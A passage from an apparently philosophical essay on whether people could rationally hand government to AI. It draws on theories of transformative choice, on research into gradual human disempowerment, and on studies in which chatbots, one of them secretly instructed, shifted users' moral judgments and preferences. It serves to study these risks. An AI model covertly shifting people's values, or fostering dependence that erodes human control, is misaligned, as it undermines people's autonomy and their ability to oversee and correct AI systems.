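Ben-Menahem objects to another of Ullmann-Margalit's arguments, which goes beyond the early essay. According to this argument, people always give reasons from within some framework, so they can't have reasons for adopting the framework itself, just as nobody can prove the axioms of a system from within it. Ben-Menahem replies that people's beliefs aren't organised like a system of axioms. People who lost faith in communism, or in life on a kibbutz, usually disliked where it had led before they questioned its foundations.

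This shows that people can have reasons for revising even their deepest commitments. But the disillusioned communists still had enough of their other values to see that something had gone wrong. A change that made every result look welcome would leave people with no basis for such a revision.

### Converting and drifting

Someone who converts, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, knows that their life is about to change but does not believe they have a genuine choice. She suspects that this was true of the Apostles when they left their families to follow Jesus, and of Tolstoy when he went to live among the peasants. Converts also tend to see their former lives as wrong or even wicked, whereas a person who has opted may still respect the life they turned down.

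The same outward act can belong to either category. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler were Jews who became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers. Ullmann-Margalit counts such cases as ordinary decisions, or sometimes as opting, because these people had weighed their options. An observer has to know how a change looked to the person making it in order to classify it.

Drifters know that they are making decisions, but never see any of them as big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who found that people can commit to a marriage or a career step by step without ever definitely deciding on it. Janis and Mann also report a study in which many lawbreakers had come to a life of crime this way.

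Drifting isn't always a mistake. Chan's encyclopedia entry, *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of love. No single smile, coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anyone, but decades later the couple may have become very different people. Few would say that they should have thought through the whole marriage before their first coffee. But people who drift never judge the course as a whole, even when it is a bad one.

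Ullmann-Margalit also suspects that people sometimes put themselves into these states. She thinks people find it hard to face a decision they know is big, irrevocable and theirs to make. Some deceive themselves about its size and treat each step as an ordinary one. Others concentrate on one option until it seems inevitable, which spares them from weighing it against the alternatives. She offers this as speculation, but it is a reason to check whether people who say they had no choice did in fact have one.

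### Three routes to a handover

Ullmann-Margalit's categories can describe a handover if the people involved share the relevant beliefs. A declared transfer, with a vote and a date, would come closest to opting, but the voters would have to believe that they could refuse, that the transfer would be permanent and that it would change what they valued. If they wrongly expected that they could reverse it at the next election, they would be drifting, even with a formal vote. The shadow of the rejected option might also fade, because the voters would remember governing themselves but their grandchildren might know of it only from schoolbooks written by an AI.

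People might also accept a handover because they think it will happen whatever they do. Like converts, they would not believe they had a choice. Those who were merely resigned would not share the convert's contempt for the old life, but the grandchildren who think it was reckless for humans ever to run a country would. People acting together may also be able to prevent a handover that none of them could prevent alone. A company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to one that uses it, so its managers may be right that they have no viable alternative. A government, or several governments acting together, might still have one.

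The third route involves no decision about a handover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. People influence economies and governments by shopping and voting, and also because neither can run without human work. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. A government that depends on taxing workers has reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position.

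The pressure to delegate comes from competition. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their rivals, and countries that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind those that don't. Each AI system might do exactly what its users asked. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

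Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. If AI takes over most paid work, the state could support everyone with the proceeds. But people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, at a time when AI-run police could stop protests before they started. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. When they wrote in January 2025, people still made most economic decisions. Automated systems handled only a small share, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations, and that share has grown since.

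Much of their paper concerns futures in which people end up poor or in danger. In the milder version, which is closer to the case of an AI government that works well and harms nobody, crime is low, public services are good, and citizens can no longer affect what the government does. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. The paper defines a social system as aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, and accepts in a note that culture shapes what people want. By that definition, a society that had taught its members to want AI rule would be well aligned. But it would still have disempowered them, because the paper defines disempowerment as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which doesn't depend on whether anyone minds.

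*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, or a serious failure alarmed the public, people might notice how much they had delegated and have to decide openly whether to continue. A society might therefore leave the gradual route partway, though leaving would be harder the later it tried.

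Gradual disempowerment resembles drifting, except that no single person takes all the steps. When a manager buys an AI system, the decision is about costs, and nobody is deciding about self-government. Citizens who had no part in any of these decisions are more like people drafted into the army. But officials who have read the warnings and still treat each new delegation as routine can't claim they had no idea the decision might be big. Ullmann-Margalit would have grounds to suspect them of self-deception.

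### Cutting a big step into small ones

Ullmann-Margalit considers it reasonable to break a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry. An academic with an offer from abroad might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide whether to stay for good. By that point, Ullmann-Margalit says, the academic will probably no longer see the decision as a case of opting.

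That could be true because the year taught her what she needed to know about the country, in which case she has had a real trial. Or the year may have changed her so much that there is little left to decide, in which case she has drifted into emigrating.

Governments use the same strategy. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit 1998) gives the example of a state that experiments with subsidies for independent film-makers before it commits to a full programme. It also mentions that psychologists have linked small steps both with steady success and with repeated error. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), in a work with the same title, recommends small steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm. He cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which participants tried to help the inhabitants of a simulated region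 by drilling wells, immunising children or improving the care of cattle. Most caused disasters because they didn't foresee how each measure would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

These experiments support taking small steps to learn about a complicated world. But Dörner's participants had the same task throughout, so they could still see when a well had done more harm than good. A person who takes small steps towards a new way of life may not have such a fixed standard.

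Sunstein observes that taking small steps can be a way of delegating a decision to one's future self. Delegation makes sense if the delegate is trustworthy and better placed to decide. The academic's future self will know more about the country. But if the steps change what she values, she hands a little more of the decision to someone with different aims each time she takes one.

### Five steps to an AI government

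Suppose a town council considers giving its work to an AI system in five steps. Each step brings 12 points of benefit in lower costs and better services, but takes away some human control. Before the first step, council members value each unit of control at 5 points. After each step, they get used to the new arrangement and value a unit of control at one point less. A step's score is 12 minus the value of the control it gives up. These numbers are invented.

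| Step | Control given up | Value of a unit when they decide | Score at that value | Score at the original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI drafts reports, and officials approve them | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. AI decides routine permits, and officials hear appeals | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. AI writes the budget, and the council can amend it | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 4. The council can only accept or veto the budget | 5 | 2 | 2 | −13 |
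| 5. The council gives up its veto and its power to dismiss the AI | 8 | 1 | 4 | −28 |

The council takes all five steps because each has a positive score when its turn comes. If the members had voted on the whole sequence at the start, they would have given it 60 − 5 × 20 = −40 and rejected it. Looking back with the value they held at the fifth step, they give it 60 − 1 × 20 = 40 and are glad they went ahead.

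If its values had stayed the same, the council would have stopped after the second step. The first two steps were a good idea even by its original standard. The council starts to drift at the third step, which looks no different from the second to the members taking it.

Making the steps reversible doesn't solve this. Suppose the council can cancel the third step without penalty. Cancelling would lose the 12 points of benefit and restore three units of control, which members now value at 6 points in total, so nobody proposes it. The original council would have valued those three units at 15 points and cancelled the step.

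In practice, going back would also become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. After a few years, the town might have nobody left who could write a budget.

Sunstein discusses a related problem, in which someone may have good reason to smoke each cigarette and still be seriously harmed by all of them together. This can happen to a smoker whose values never change, if he never adds up the damage. The council is in a worse position, because its values have changed by the fifth step and adding everything up would only reassure it.

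The example assumes that the value of control falls, and only evidence about people who use AI can show whether it does. Even if it fell exactly as in the table, the change could be derived or fundamental, in Strohmaier and Messerli's terms. If members wanted control mainly to prevent bad decisions on permits, several years of fair decisions would give them good reason to want less of it, and the trial would have worked. But they may instead have stopped caring about control because they no longer exercise it. Both explanations fit the same numbers, so the council can't tell from its own growing contentment which is true.

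Before the first step, members could write down which results would make them stop, and ask people from a town without AI government to check for those results later. They could also vote on the whole sequence at the outset, and then on each step. They would then know they were facing a big decision, and would be opting even if they carried it out gradually.

Sunstein suggests that smokers adopt a rule, such as only having a cigarette after dinner. The council might similarly adopt a rule never to give up its power to amend the budget. This would prevent the drift, but it would also bind later members who had learned from experience that the power was useless. A weaker rule, which they could set aside for good enough reasons, would avoid that problem. But the later members would decide which reasons were good enough, and their values might have changed by then.

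The fifth step is harder to try out than the others. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that some big decisions can't be reduced to ordinary ones, and taking this step is one of them. A town can test an AI government that it can dismiss, but even a successful test gives only indirect evidence of how the AI would govern, or how the residents would feel about it, once they could no longer dismiss it.

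## Evidence that using AI changes what people want

The example of the town council assumed that using AI changes what people want. Together, five studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether contact with AI can change people's preferences at all, and whether the change lasts. None measured how much people care about humans running the government.

### How much people change their minds anyway

People's moral judgments change even when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 of these choices, including six pairs of patients that appeared twice, with the details shuffled so that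 people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. The researchers also worked out how much weight each person gave to each detail in each session. These weights matched slightly less well between sessions that were further apart, so some of the change may have been a gradual shift in how people decided.

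Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, in which someone reconsiders and reaches a new view, from noise such as tiredness. Some participants relied more and more on the one detail they cared about most. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these participants were working out what they really thought or cutting corners.

A change in people's answers after two weeks of using AI proves little without a comparison group. A consistent shift in the direction a chatbot was pushing is better evidence, because random variation would be unlikely to produce it.

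### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could push moral judgments in a chosen direction. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

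For four of the events, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by mentioning the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasised the harm done and the duties neglected. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. For the other four events, a different chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the events again 14 to 16 days later.

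| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about other topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These effects are large on Cohen's d, a measure of effect size on which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The shift towards leniency was 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. The shift towards strictness was 1.58 just after the conversation and had risen to more than 2 after two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the increases were not statistically significant.

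The study's design makes the chatbot's lasting effect hard to measure. The chatbot nearly always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Someone who gives an event an 8 partly on a whim will probably rate it lower next time. To check for this, the researchers looked at events with similarly high or low first ratings that the chatbot hadn't discussed. Those ratings held steady during the session while the ratings of discussed events changed, so the immediate effect looks real. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings of the undiscussed events had fallen too. The chatbot probably had a lasting effect, but some of the drop would have happened without it.

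The comparison conversations were also about unrelated topics. Thinking about a manager's motives for five minutes might soften someone's view of him even if nobody argues for leniency.

It is also doubtful that the participants' values changed, though the paper's title suggests they did. The researchers chose events that people in a pilot study had found only moderately wrong. They also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and those ratings followed the chatbot much less consistently. Someone whose values had become more lenient would probably have wanted lighter punishments too. A participant who came to believe that the manager was under pressure might have applied the same values to a different understanding of what happened. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, that would be a derived change rather than a fundamental one.

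### A shift that passed within minutes

People more often ask a chatbot to help them think than to change their morals. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied this kind of use with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote advice for the person who posted it, and answered questions about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that the person and their partner liked.

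In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that set out considerations from the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

The questionnaire measured how much people prioritised personal values, such as success and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from people placing more weight on self-enhancement values, which include achievement and power. The three chatbots had similar effects, and people's ratings of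 their chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved.

By the end of the third round, the effect had disappeared. The differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Half the participants finished the entire session in under 29 minutes, so the shift lasted only minutes.

The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether the exchange itself or the extra time spent on the dilemma caused the shift.

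### Why one change lasted and the other didn't

The two experiments measured different things. At the two-week follow-up in Hong Kong, participants rated the same eight events again, so they could have remembered the chatbot's arguments or their own last answers. The American participants had a new dilemma and new questions each time. Someone can keep a new opinion about one manager for years without becoming more lenient in general, and the Hong Kong experiment included no new events to test for a general change.

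The chatbots were also designed to do different things. One gave people arguments for a conclusion, which they may go on finding convincing long after the conversation. The others were supposed to help people think without steering them. Rahman and colleagues suggest that these conversations briefly changed which values people had in mind. On their account, a person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, but the values that influence a particular decision depend on the situation. Talking through a job offer might bring ambition to mind, and discussing a family dilemma might then replace it with another value. This explanation fits the timing, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

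Shifts in general values don't always fade so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. The effects of a deliberate attempt to change values may therefore last longer than those of accidental influence. But the Hong Kong and American experiments differed in the chatbot's purpose and the kind of judgment they measured, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference mattered.

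Even a shift in what people want that fades when the situation that caused it ends can have permanent results if they make an irrevocable decision before it fades. For example, if people vote on a permanent handover right after discussing it with an AI, a change in their priorities that lasts only a few hours could determine how their grandchildren are governed.

A temporary shift could also last as long as its cause does. The Americans went back to thinking without AI after one conversation, but residents of a town with an AI government might consult it all day, so the effect might never have time to wear off. Or they might get used to the AI and stop reacting to it. A single conversation can't show which would happen.

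### When use creates a preference for more use

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people want to talk about their feelings with an AI or a person. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. They then spent five minutes exchanging messages with one or the other, assigned at random, so many didn't get the partner they wanted.

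Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of the 415 who had talked to a human. Most of the gap arose because talking to a human made people less likely to prefer an AI. The share who preferred an AI fell from about 62 to 45.5 per cent in the human group, and rose only from about 68 to 70.1 per cent in the AI group. Participants had expected strangers to be more judgmental than they turned out to be.

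The month-long study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, gives better evidence that using AI can itself make people prefer AI more. For 28 days, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

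| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. These effects are small (Cohen's d of 0.12). The group with non-personal topics hardly changed, so simply getting used to ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the results. Most people in every group would still choose a human.

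An option is self-endorsing if choosing it leads to values that rank it best. In the original example, both AI government and self-government are self-endorsing. The five-minute experiments measured a small case of the same pattern. The two groups ended up almost 25 percentage points apart, or about 19 after subtracting their initial difference. Because partners were assigned at random, roughly a fifth of participants or more would apparently have chosen an AI after talking to an AI and a human after talking to a human. These people's answers about which partner was better would mainly reflect which one they had just talked to.

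After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. This doesn't mean that their values had changed, because someone who wants a good listener and discovers that an AI is one has only learned something about AI.

That explanation works less well for one result of the month-long study. Participants could pick both options, so discovering that ChatGPT was a good listener gave them a reason to add it to their answer, but not to drop humans. Yet in the group with personal topics, the share who would choose a human fell by ten percentage points. Some people may have ticked only their favourite option. Others may have come to want human company less when they had something personal to discuss, which would be closer to the change that worries the predecessors.

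If a company gave people an AI confidant for a month and then asked whether they wanted to keep it, the trial itself would have created some of the demand it found. Shi and colleagues asked about preferences but didn't track whom people actually turned to. They also took their last measurement on day 28, so their results don't show whether the new preference outlasted the daily conversations.

### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

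Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in ordinary use. They had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One risk was that users would hand over their moral judgments, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner was toxic and accepting whatever Claude told them. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The risk was higher for personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions.

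The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. They found no signs of distorted value judgments in this sample, but they did find some in a separate set of conversations that users had rated.

Their classification allows that people can learn something about morality from an AI. In one example, a user asks how a good person would treat a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries the user and what matters most to them, and the user works out an answer. The researchers count this as healthy. They class a conversation as severe if, for instance, the user relies on the AI across several major areas of life and says they trust its judgment more than their own. They treat pushing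 back against the AI as a sign that users are clarifying their own values.

This test identifies people who have stopped thinking for themselves, but it can miss subtler influence. The chatbots in the American experiment would probably pass because they left the decision to the user, yet their users' priorities shifted. The test might also flag someone who sensibly defers to good advice.

More seriously, looking for regret can't detect a change so thorough that people are glad of it, as the grandchildren are. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing. They also examined conversations separately rather than following users over time. Finding no distorted value judgments is therefore weak evidence that lasting changes are rare.

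A user's approval isn't a reliable sign that a conversation was harmless either. Among the rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

### From a month to a generation

The longest of these experiments lasted 28 days, and we can't simply project its results forward. Among people who discussed personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in a month. At that rate, all of them would choose it within another five months, which is hard to believe. The trend may level off once the people who are easiest to win over have switched. But it could also speed up if people's friends turned to AI too and lost the habit of listening. Shi and colleagues say it is hard to tell where the process would stop.

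None of the experiments found a personal transformation, the change in core preferences that Paul's argument requires. People can change their minds about whom to confide in without changing what they want from life. The American questionnaire came closest to measuring core preferences, but the shift it detected disappeared within minutes. There is better evidence for lasting changes in particular judgments, but these matter less to the handover puzzle.

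The people in the experiments were also adults, who already had values that researchers could measure before and after. Children who grow up with AI have no earlier adult values to compare with their later ones, so researchers would have to follow children who grew up with different amounts of AI into adulthood and compare their values. Even then, parents who let their children use AI a lot probably differ from parents who don't, and some of the difference in values would come from the parents.

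## Whose preferences should decide: present, future or combined

The experiments leave open whether living with AI would change anyone's core preferences. Suppose that it would, and that handing government over to AI depends on the vote of Nora, who is forty and wants humans in charge. She knows that she will come to prefer AI government by the time she is sixty if the handover goes ahead, and that her values will stay as they are if humans keep control. The table uses invented numbers to show how she scores each option by each set of values.

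| | Keeping control | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's present values | 10 | 2 |
| The values a handover would give her | 3 | 14 |

### Present preferences only

If only her present values count, Nora keeps control, because that option scores 10 and a handover scores 2. One argument for counting only present values is that decision theory is about how to pursue the aims a person has, and Nora doesn't have the aims a handover would give her. She may also already care about being content at sixty. If so, the 2 includes that concern, and giving her later values a separate weight would count it twice.

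People can also have desires now about a future in which they will no longer have those desires. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) distinguishes desires that people hold only on condition that they last from desires that express ideals. Someone may want to marry only if they would still want it once married, whereas a person who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and stopped minding. If Nora's wish for human control is an ideal of this kind, learning that she will lose the wish gives her no reason to give it up now.

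In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

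People can normally release others from promises made to them, unless something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette from a friend who has promised not to give him one. In Parfit's story, the wife sees nothing wrong with her husband's judgement. Parfit thinks she may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the middle-aged man can't release her on his behalf. *Parfit and the Russians* notes that the story illustrates what Parfit's account of personal identity means for promises. On that account, a person's connections to their past weaken by degrees, so a great change of character can be like one self giving way to another.

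The story may persuade readers partly because they like the young man's ideals. Suppose that at fifteen he had adored the estates and had bound himself never to give them away. Judged by his preferences at the time, binding himself would also have been right, and it would have stopped the socialist he became from giving the estates away. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, makes a similar objection to the idea that people should choose the plan they now like best and follow it to the letter. On that view, someone with a plan for their whole life could never rationally act on a new preference.

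Relying on present preferences can also be self-defeating. In Pettigrew's example, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media and would rather spend none than thirty. Once they have logged on, they will want thirty. If they act on their present preferences at each moment, they will log on and stay for half an hour, the outcome they like least both beforehand and afterwards. If they foresee this, they can stay offline and get their second choice. Or they can install an app that cuts them off after five minutes, which serves the same purpose as the Russian's document.

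Foresight would also have helped the town council that gave its work to an AI system in five steps. If the members always vote by their present values but can predict how those values will change, they stop after the third step. By then they value a unit of control at 2 points, and they can see that the fourth step would lead to the fifth. Together, those two steps would bring 24 points of benefit but take away control they value at 26. By the council's original values, stopping after three steps is worth 36 − 5 × 7 = 1, much better than the −40 for all five but worse than the 4 from a binding rule to stop after two.

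A binding rule like this makes sense only if the person's earlier values should take priority. That is easy to accept for social media, because the person soon returns to those values, but harder for the Russian and Nora, who don't return to theirs.

### The preferences one will have

Nora's later self will live with the result for longer than her present self. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that someone who asks what would be best for her is asking on behalf of her future self, so her future preferences are the ones that matter. Bricker (2014, first published in 1980), in *Prudence*, goes further. He defines prudent people as those who try to satisfy the preferences they have over their whole lives, including past and future ones. Such people therefore make themselves want what they are going to get, whenever they can. Bricker doesn't claim that it is rational to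 be prudent in this sense.

Pettigrew describes a case that is hard for anyone who relies on future preferences. A man is strongly opposed to adopting a child, and his government secretly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed that governments may steer people's choices if those people would approve, "as judged by themselves". This man approves, but the government has still plainly violated his autonomy. His later approval may be evidence, but it cannot justify the choice, just as the lobotomy patients' contentment could not justify the operation.

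Nora's future preferences also depend on how she votes. If she keeps control, she will have her present values, by which keeping control is best, but if she votes for a handover, she will have the other set, by which the handover is best. She can't find out which preferences to follow without first knowing how she will vote.

Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a choice that will change their values ask which preferences they would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that the answer often changes along with their other preferences. For example, Nora at forty would hate to become someone who trusts machines to govern, but at sixty she would be glad that she had.

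### Judging each life by the person living it

Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, they will prefer it to the other. He also imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. In both cases, the person's preferences can't determine which life is better for them, because those preferences depend on the choice.

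Bykvist's solution, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), is to compare how much the person would favour each life while living it. Nora would give 10 to keeping control if humans kept it, and 14 to a handover if it happened. On this view, the handover is better for her. The 2 and the 3 don't count because, he argues, how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, accepts this solution in its broadest form.

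The method also settles some cases in which people will regret either choice. In one of Bykvist's examples, which fits the marriage case, a person who stays single would score being single at −2 and being married at 0. If the same person married, they would score being single at 8 and being married at 6. They would prefer the other life either way, but they would like being married and dislike being single once they were living that life, so marrying is better for them.

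Bykvist asks how well a life goes for the person living it, but Nora may be voting on something else. If she thinks humans ought to govern themselves, the fact that she would enjoy being governed by AI isn't decisive. The man whose government tricked him into adopting is also a problem for Bykvist's method, since he may love his new life more than he would have loved his old one. Bykvist assumes that preferences which aren't rational or autonomous have already been excluded, but his method gives Nora no way to tell whether the change in her values would be autonomous.

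The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* describes another proposal, by R.A. Briggs, which gives priority to the preferences people actually have over those they would have had if things had gone differently, but doesn't favour present preferences over future ones. In its simplest form, with equal weight on Nora's present and later values, this proposal also makes the answer depend on her choice. If the handover happens, she actually has both sets of values at different times, so the handover scores (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 and keeping control scores (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5. If it doesn't happen, she only ever has her present values, so keeping control scores 10 and the handover scores 2.

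Bykvist had already objected to relying on actual preferences for this reason. Nora would have to know how she was going to vote before she could work out which vote was right, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. Using the preferences people have in the actual world to judge every option would avoid this problem, but it would mean judging a very different life by the tastes of someone who never lived it. Bykvist thinks that defeats the purpose of a theory about preferences.

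### A weighted sum

Nora could combine her different sets of values instead of choosing one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of selves who take turns making decisions. In his account, the present self decides for the whole group. It owes some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, and it may owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Each option's score is a weighted average of the utilities that these selves give it.

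Let *w* be the weight on Nora's present values, with the rest on the values she will have later. The handover scores 2*w* + 14(1 − *w*), or 14 − 12*w*. If humans keep control, her values don't change, so that option scores 10 whatever the weights. The handover scores higher only if 14 − 12*w* is more than 10, so *w* must be below one third. For example, the handover scores 11 with a quarter of the weight on her present values, but only 8 with half.

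Pettigrew leaves the 3 out of this calculation because he averages only over the selves who would exist if Nora chose the option being scored. If she also counted the opinion of the self that a handover would have produced, keeping control would score 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 7*w*. The handover would then win whenever *w* was below 11/19, or about 58 per cent, so Nora could have to vote for it even if she gave most of the weight to her present values.

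Counting past preferences can also change the result. Suppose that in her twenties Nora gave up a career to campaign for self-government, and scored keeping control at 10 and a handover at 0. If she gives her present preferences 25 per cent of the weight, her future ones 60 per cent and her past ones 15 per cent, the handover scores 0.5 + 8.4 + 0 = 8.9 and loses to keeping control. If she ignores her past preferences and raises the weight on her future ones to 75 per cent, the handover scores 11 and wins.

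Pettigrew thinks a self should get more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one by shared memories, beliefs and values. So the more a handover would change what Nora cares about, the less her later approval should count. But he places few strict limits on the weights, and says our duties to our other selves don't fix them exactly. Nora might reasonably give her present self either a quarter or half of the weight, so his theory may allow her to vote either way.

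The method is most worrying when a choice would turn someone into a fanatic. If the handover made Nora so devoted to AI government that she scored it at 100 instead of 14, the method would favour the handover unless her present values had about 92 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew can give less weight to a future self so unlike the present one, but the answer then depends heavily on how much less, and the mathematics doesn't determine that.

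Paul made a more basic objection in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book. As *Transformative Experience* reports, she thinks the method treats our future selves as third parties, because it combines their preferences much as a society might combine those of its citizens. But Nora is deciding whether to become one of these future selves, not settling a dispute between two other women. She might use the average to be fair to the woman of sixty and still have no reason to become her.

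Pettigrew accepts the comparison with a group, so he and Paul disagree about what a person is. Paul's objection doesn't show that the weighted average gives the wrong answer, or what the right one would be. It is also weaker when the people who will judge the result are not the people who made the choice, as may be true of the successors in a handover.

### Whether the scores can be compared

All these sums depend on a point meaning the same to Nora at sixty as it did at forty. A utility function doesn't guarantee this, because its unit and zero are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If we halved every number on Nora's later scale, she would have exactly the same preferences at sixty, but the handover would score 7 instead of 14. Its weighted score would be 2*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 5*w*, which never reaches 10. The handover would then lose whatever the weights, and on Bykvist's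 method too.

Moving the zero can have the same effect. If we subtracted 5 from each of the later scores, the handover would still score 11 points higher than keeping control on that scale. But its later score would be only 9, and no weighting of 2 and 9 can beat 10. Nora needs some way to line up the two scales before she can use the weighted sum.

Pettigrew proposes scaling one utility function to the other by "matching intervals", which means using a difference in value that has stayed the same while other values changed. Suppose Nora cares exactly as much at sixty as at forty about having a day without a migraine instead of a day with one. If the difference is 5 points on her present scale and 10 on the later one, the later scale's units are half the size, so she should halve its numbers. If each kind of day also matters to her exactly as much as before, she can align the zero points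 of the two scales as well.

It is unclear how Nora could know that she will care about migraines exactly as much as before. That claim already compares the strength of her preferences at two times, which is what the method was supposed to make possible. Her behaviour might be some evidence, since it would be odd to insist that she cared twice as much if she would give up the same amount of sleep, money and time with friends to avoid a migraine. But those things may also have come to matter more or less to her. The method is most convincing for changes that leave most of a person's values alone, and a handover might not be one. According to the encyclopedia entry, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare also suggests that such comparisons are hard to make.

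A simpler method, the zero-one rule, gives 0 to each self's worst option and 1 to its best. With only two options, keeping control scores 1 and the handover scores 1 − *w*, so the handover can at best tie.

Baumann objects that this makes satisfaction depend on which options a person happens to consider. Suppose that at sixty Nora learns of an even better AI government in another country, which she scores at 28 on her later scale. Her own government's score then falls from 1 to (14 − 3) / (28 − 3) = 0.44, although it has not got worse. Baumann compares using such scores across selves to calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in the marathon.

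### When both options are self-endorsing

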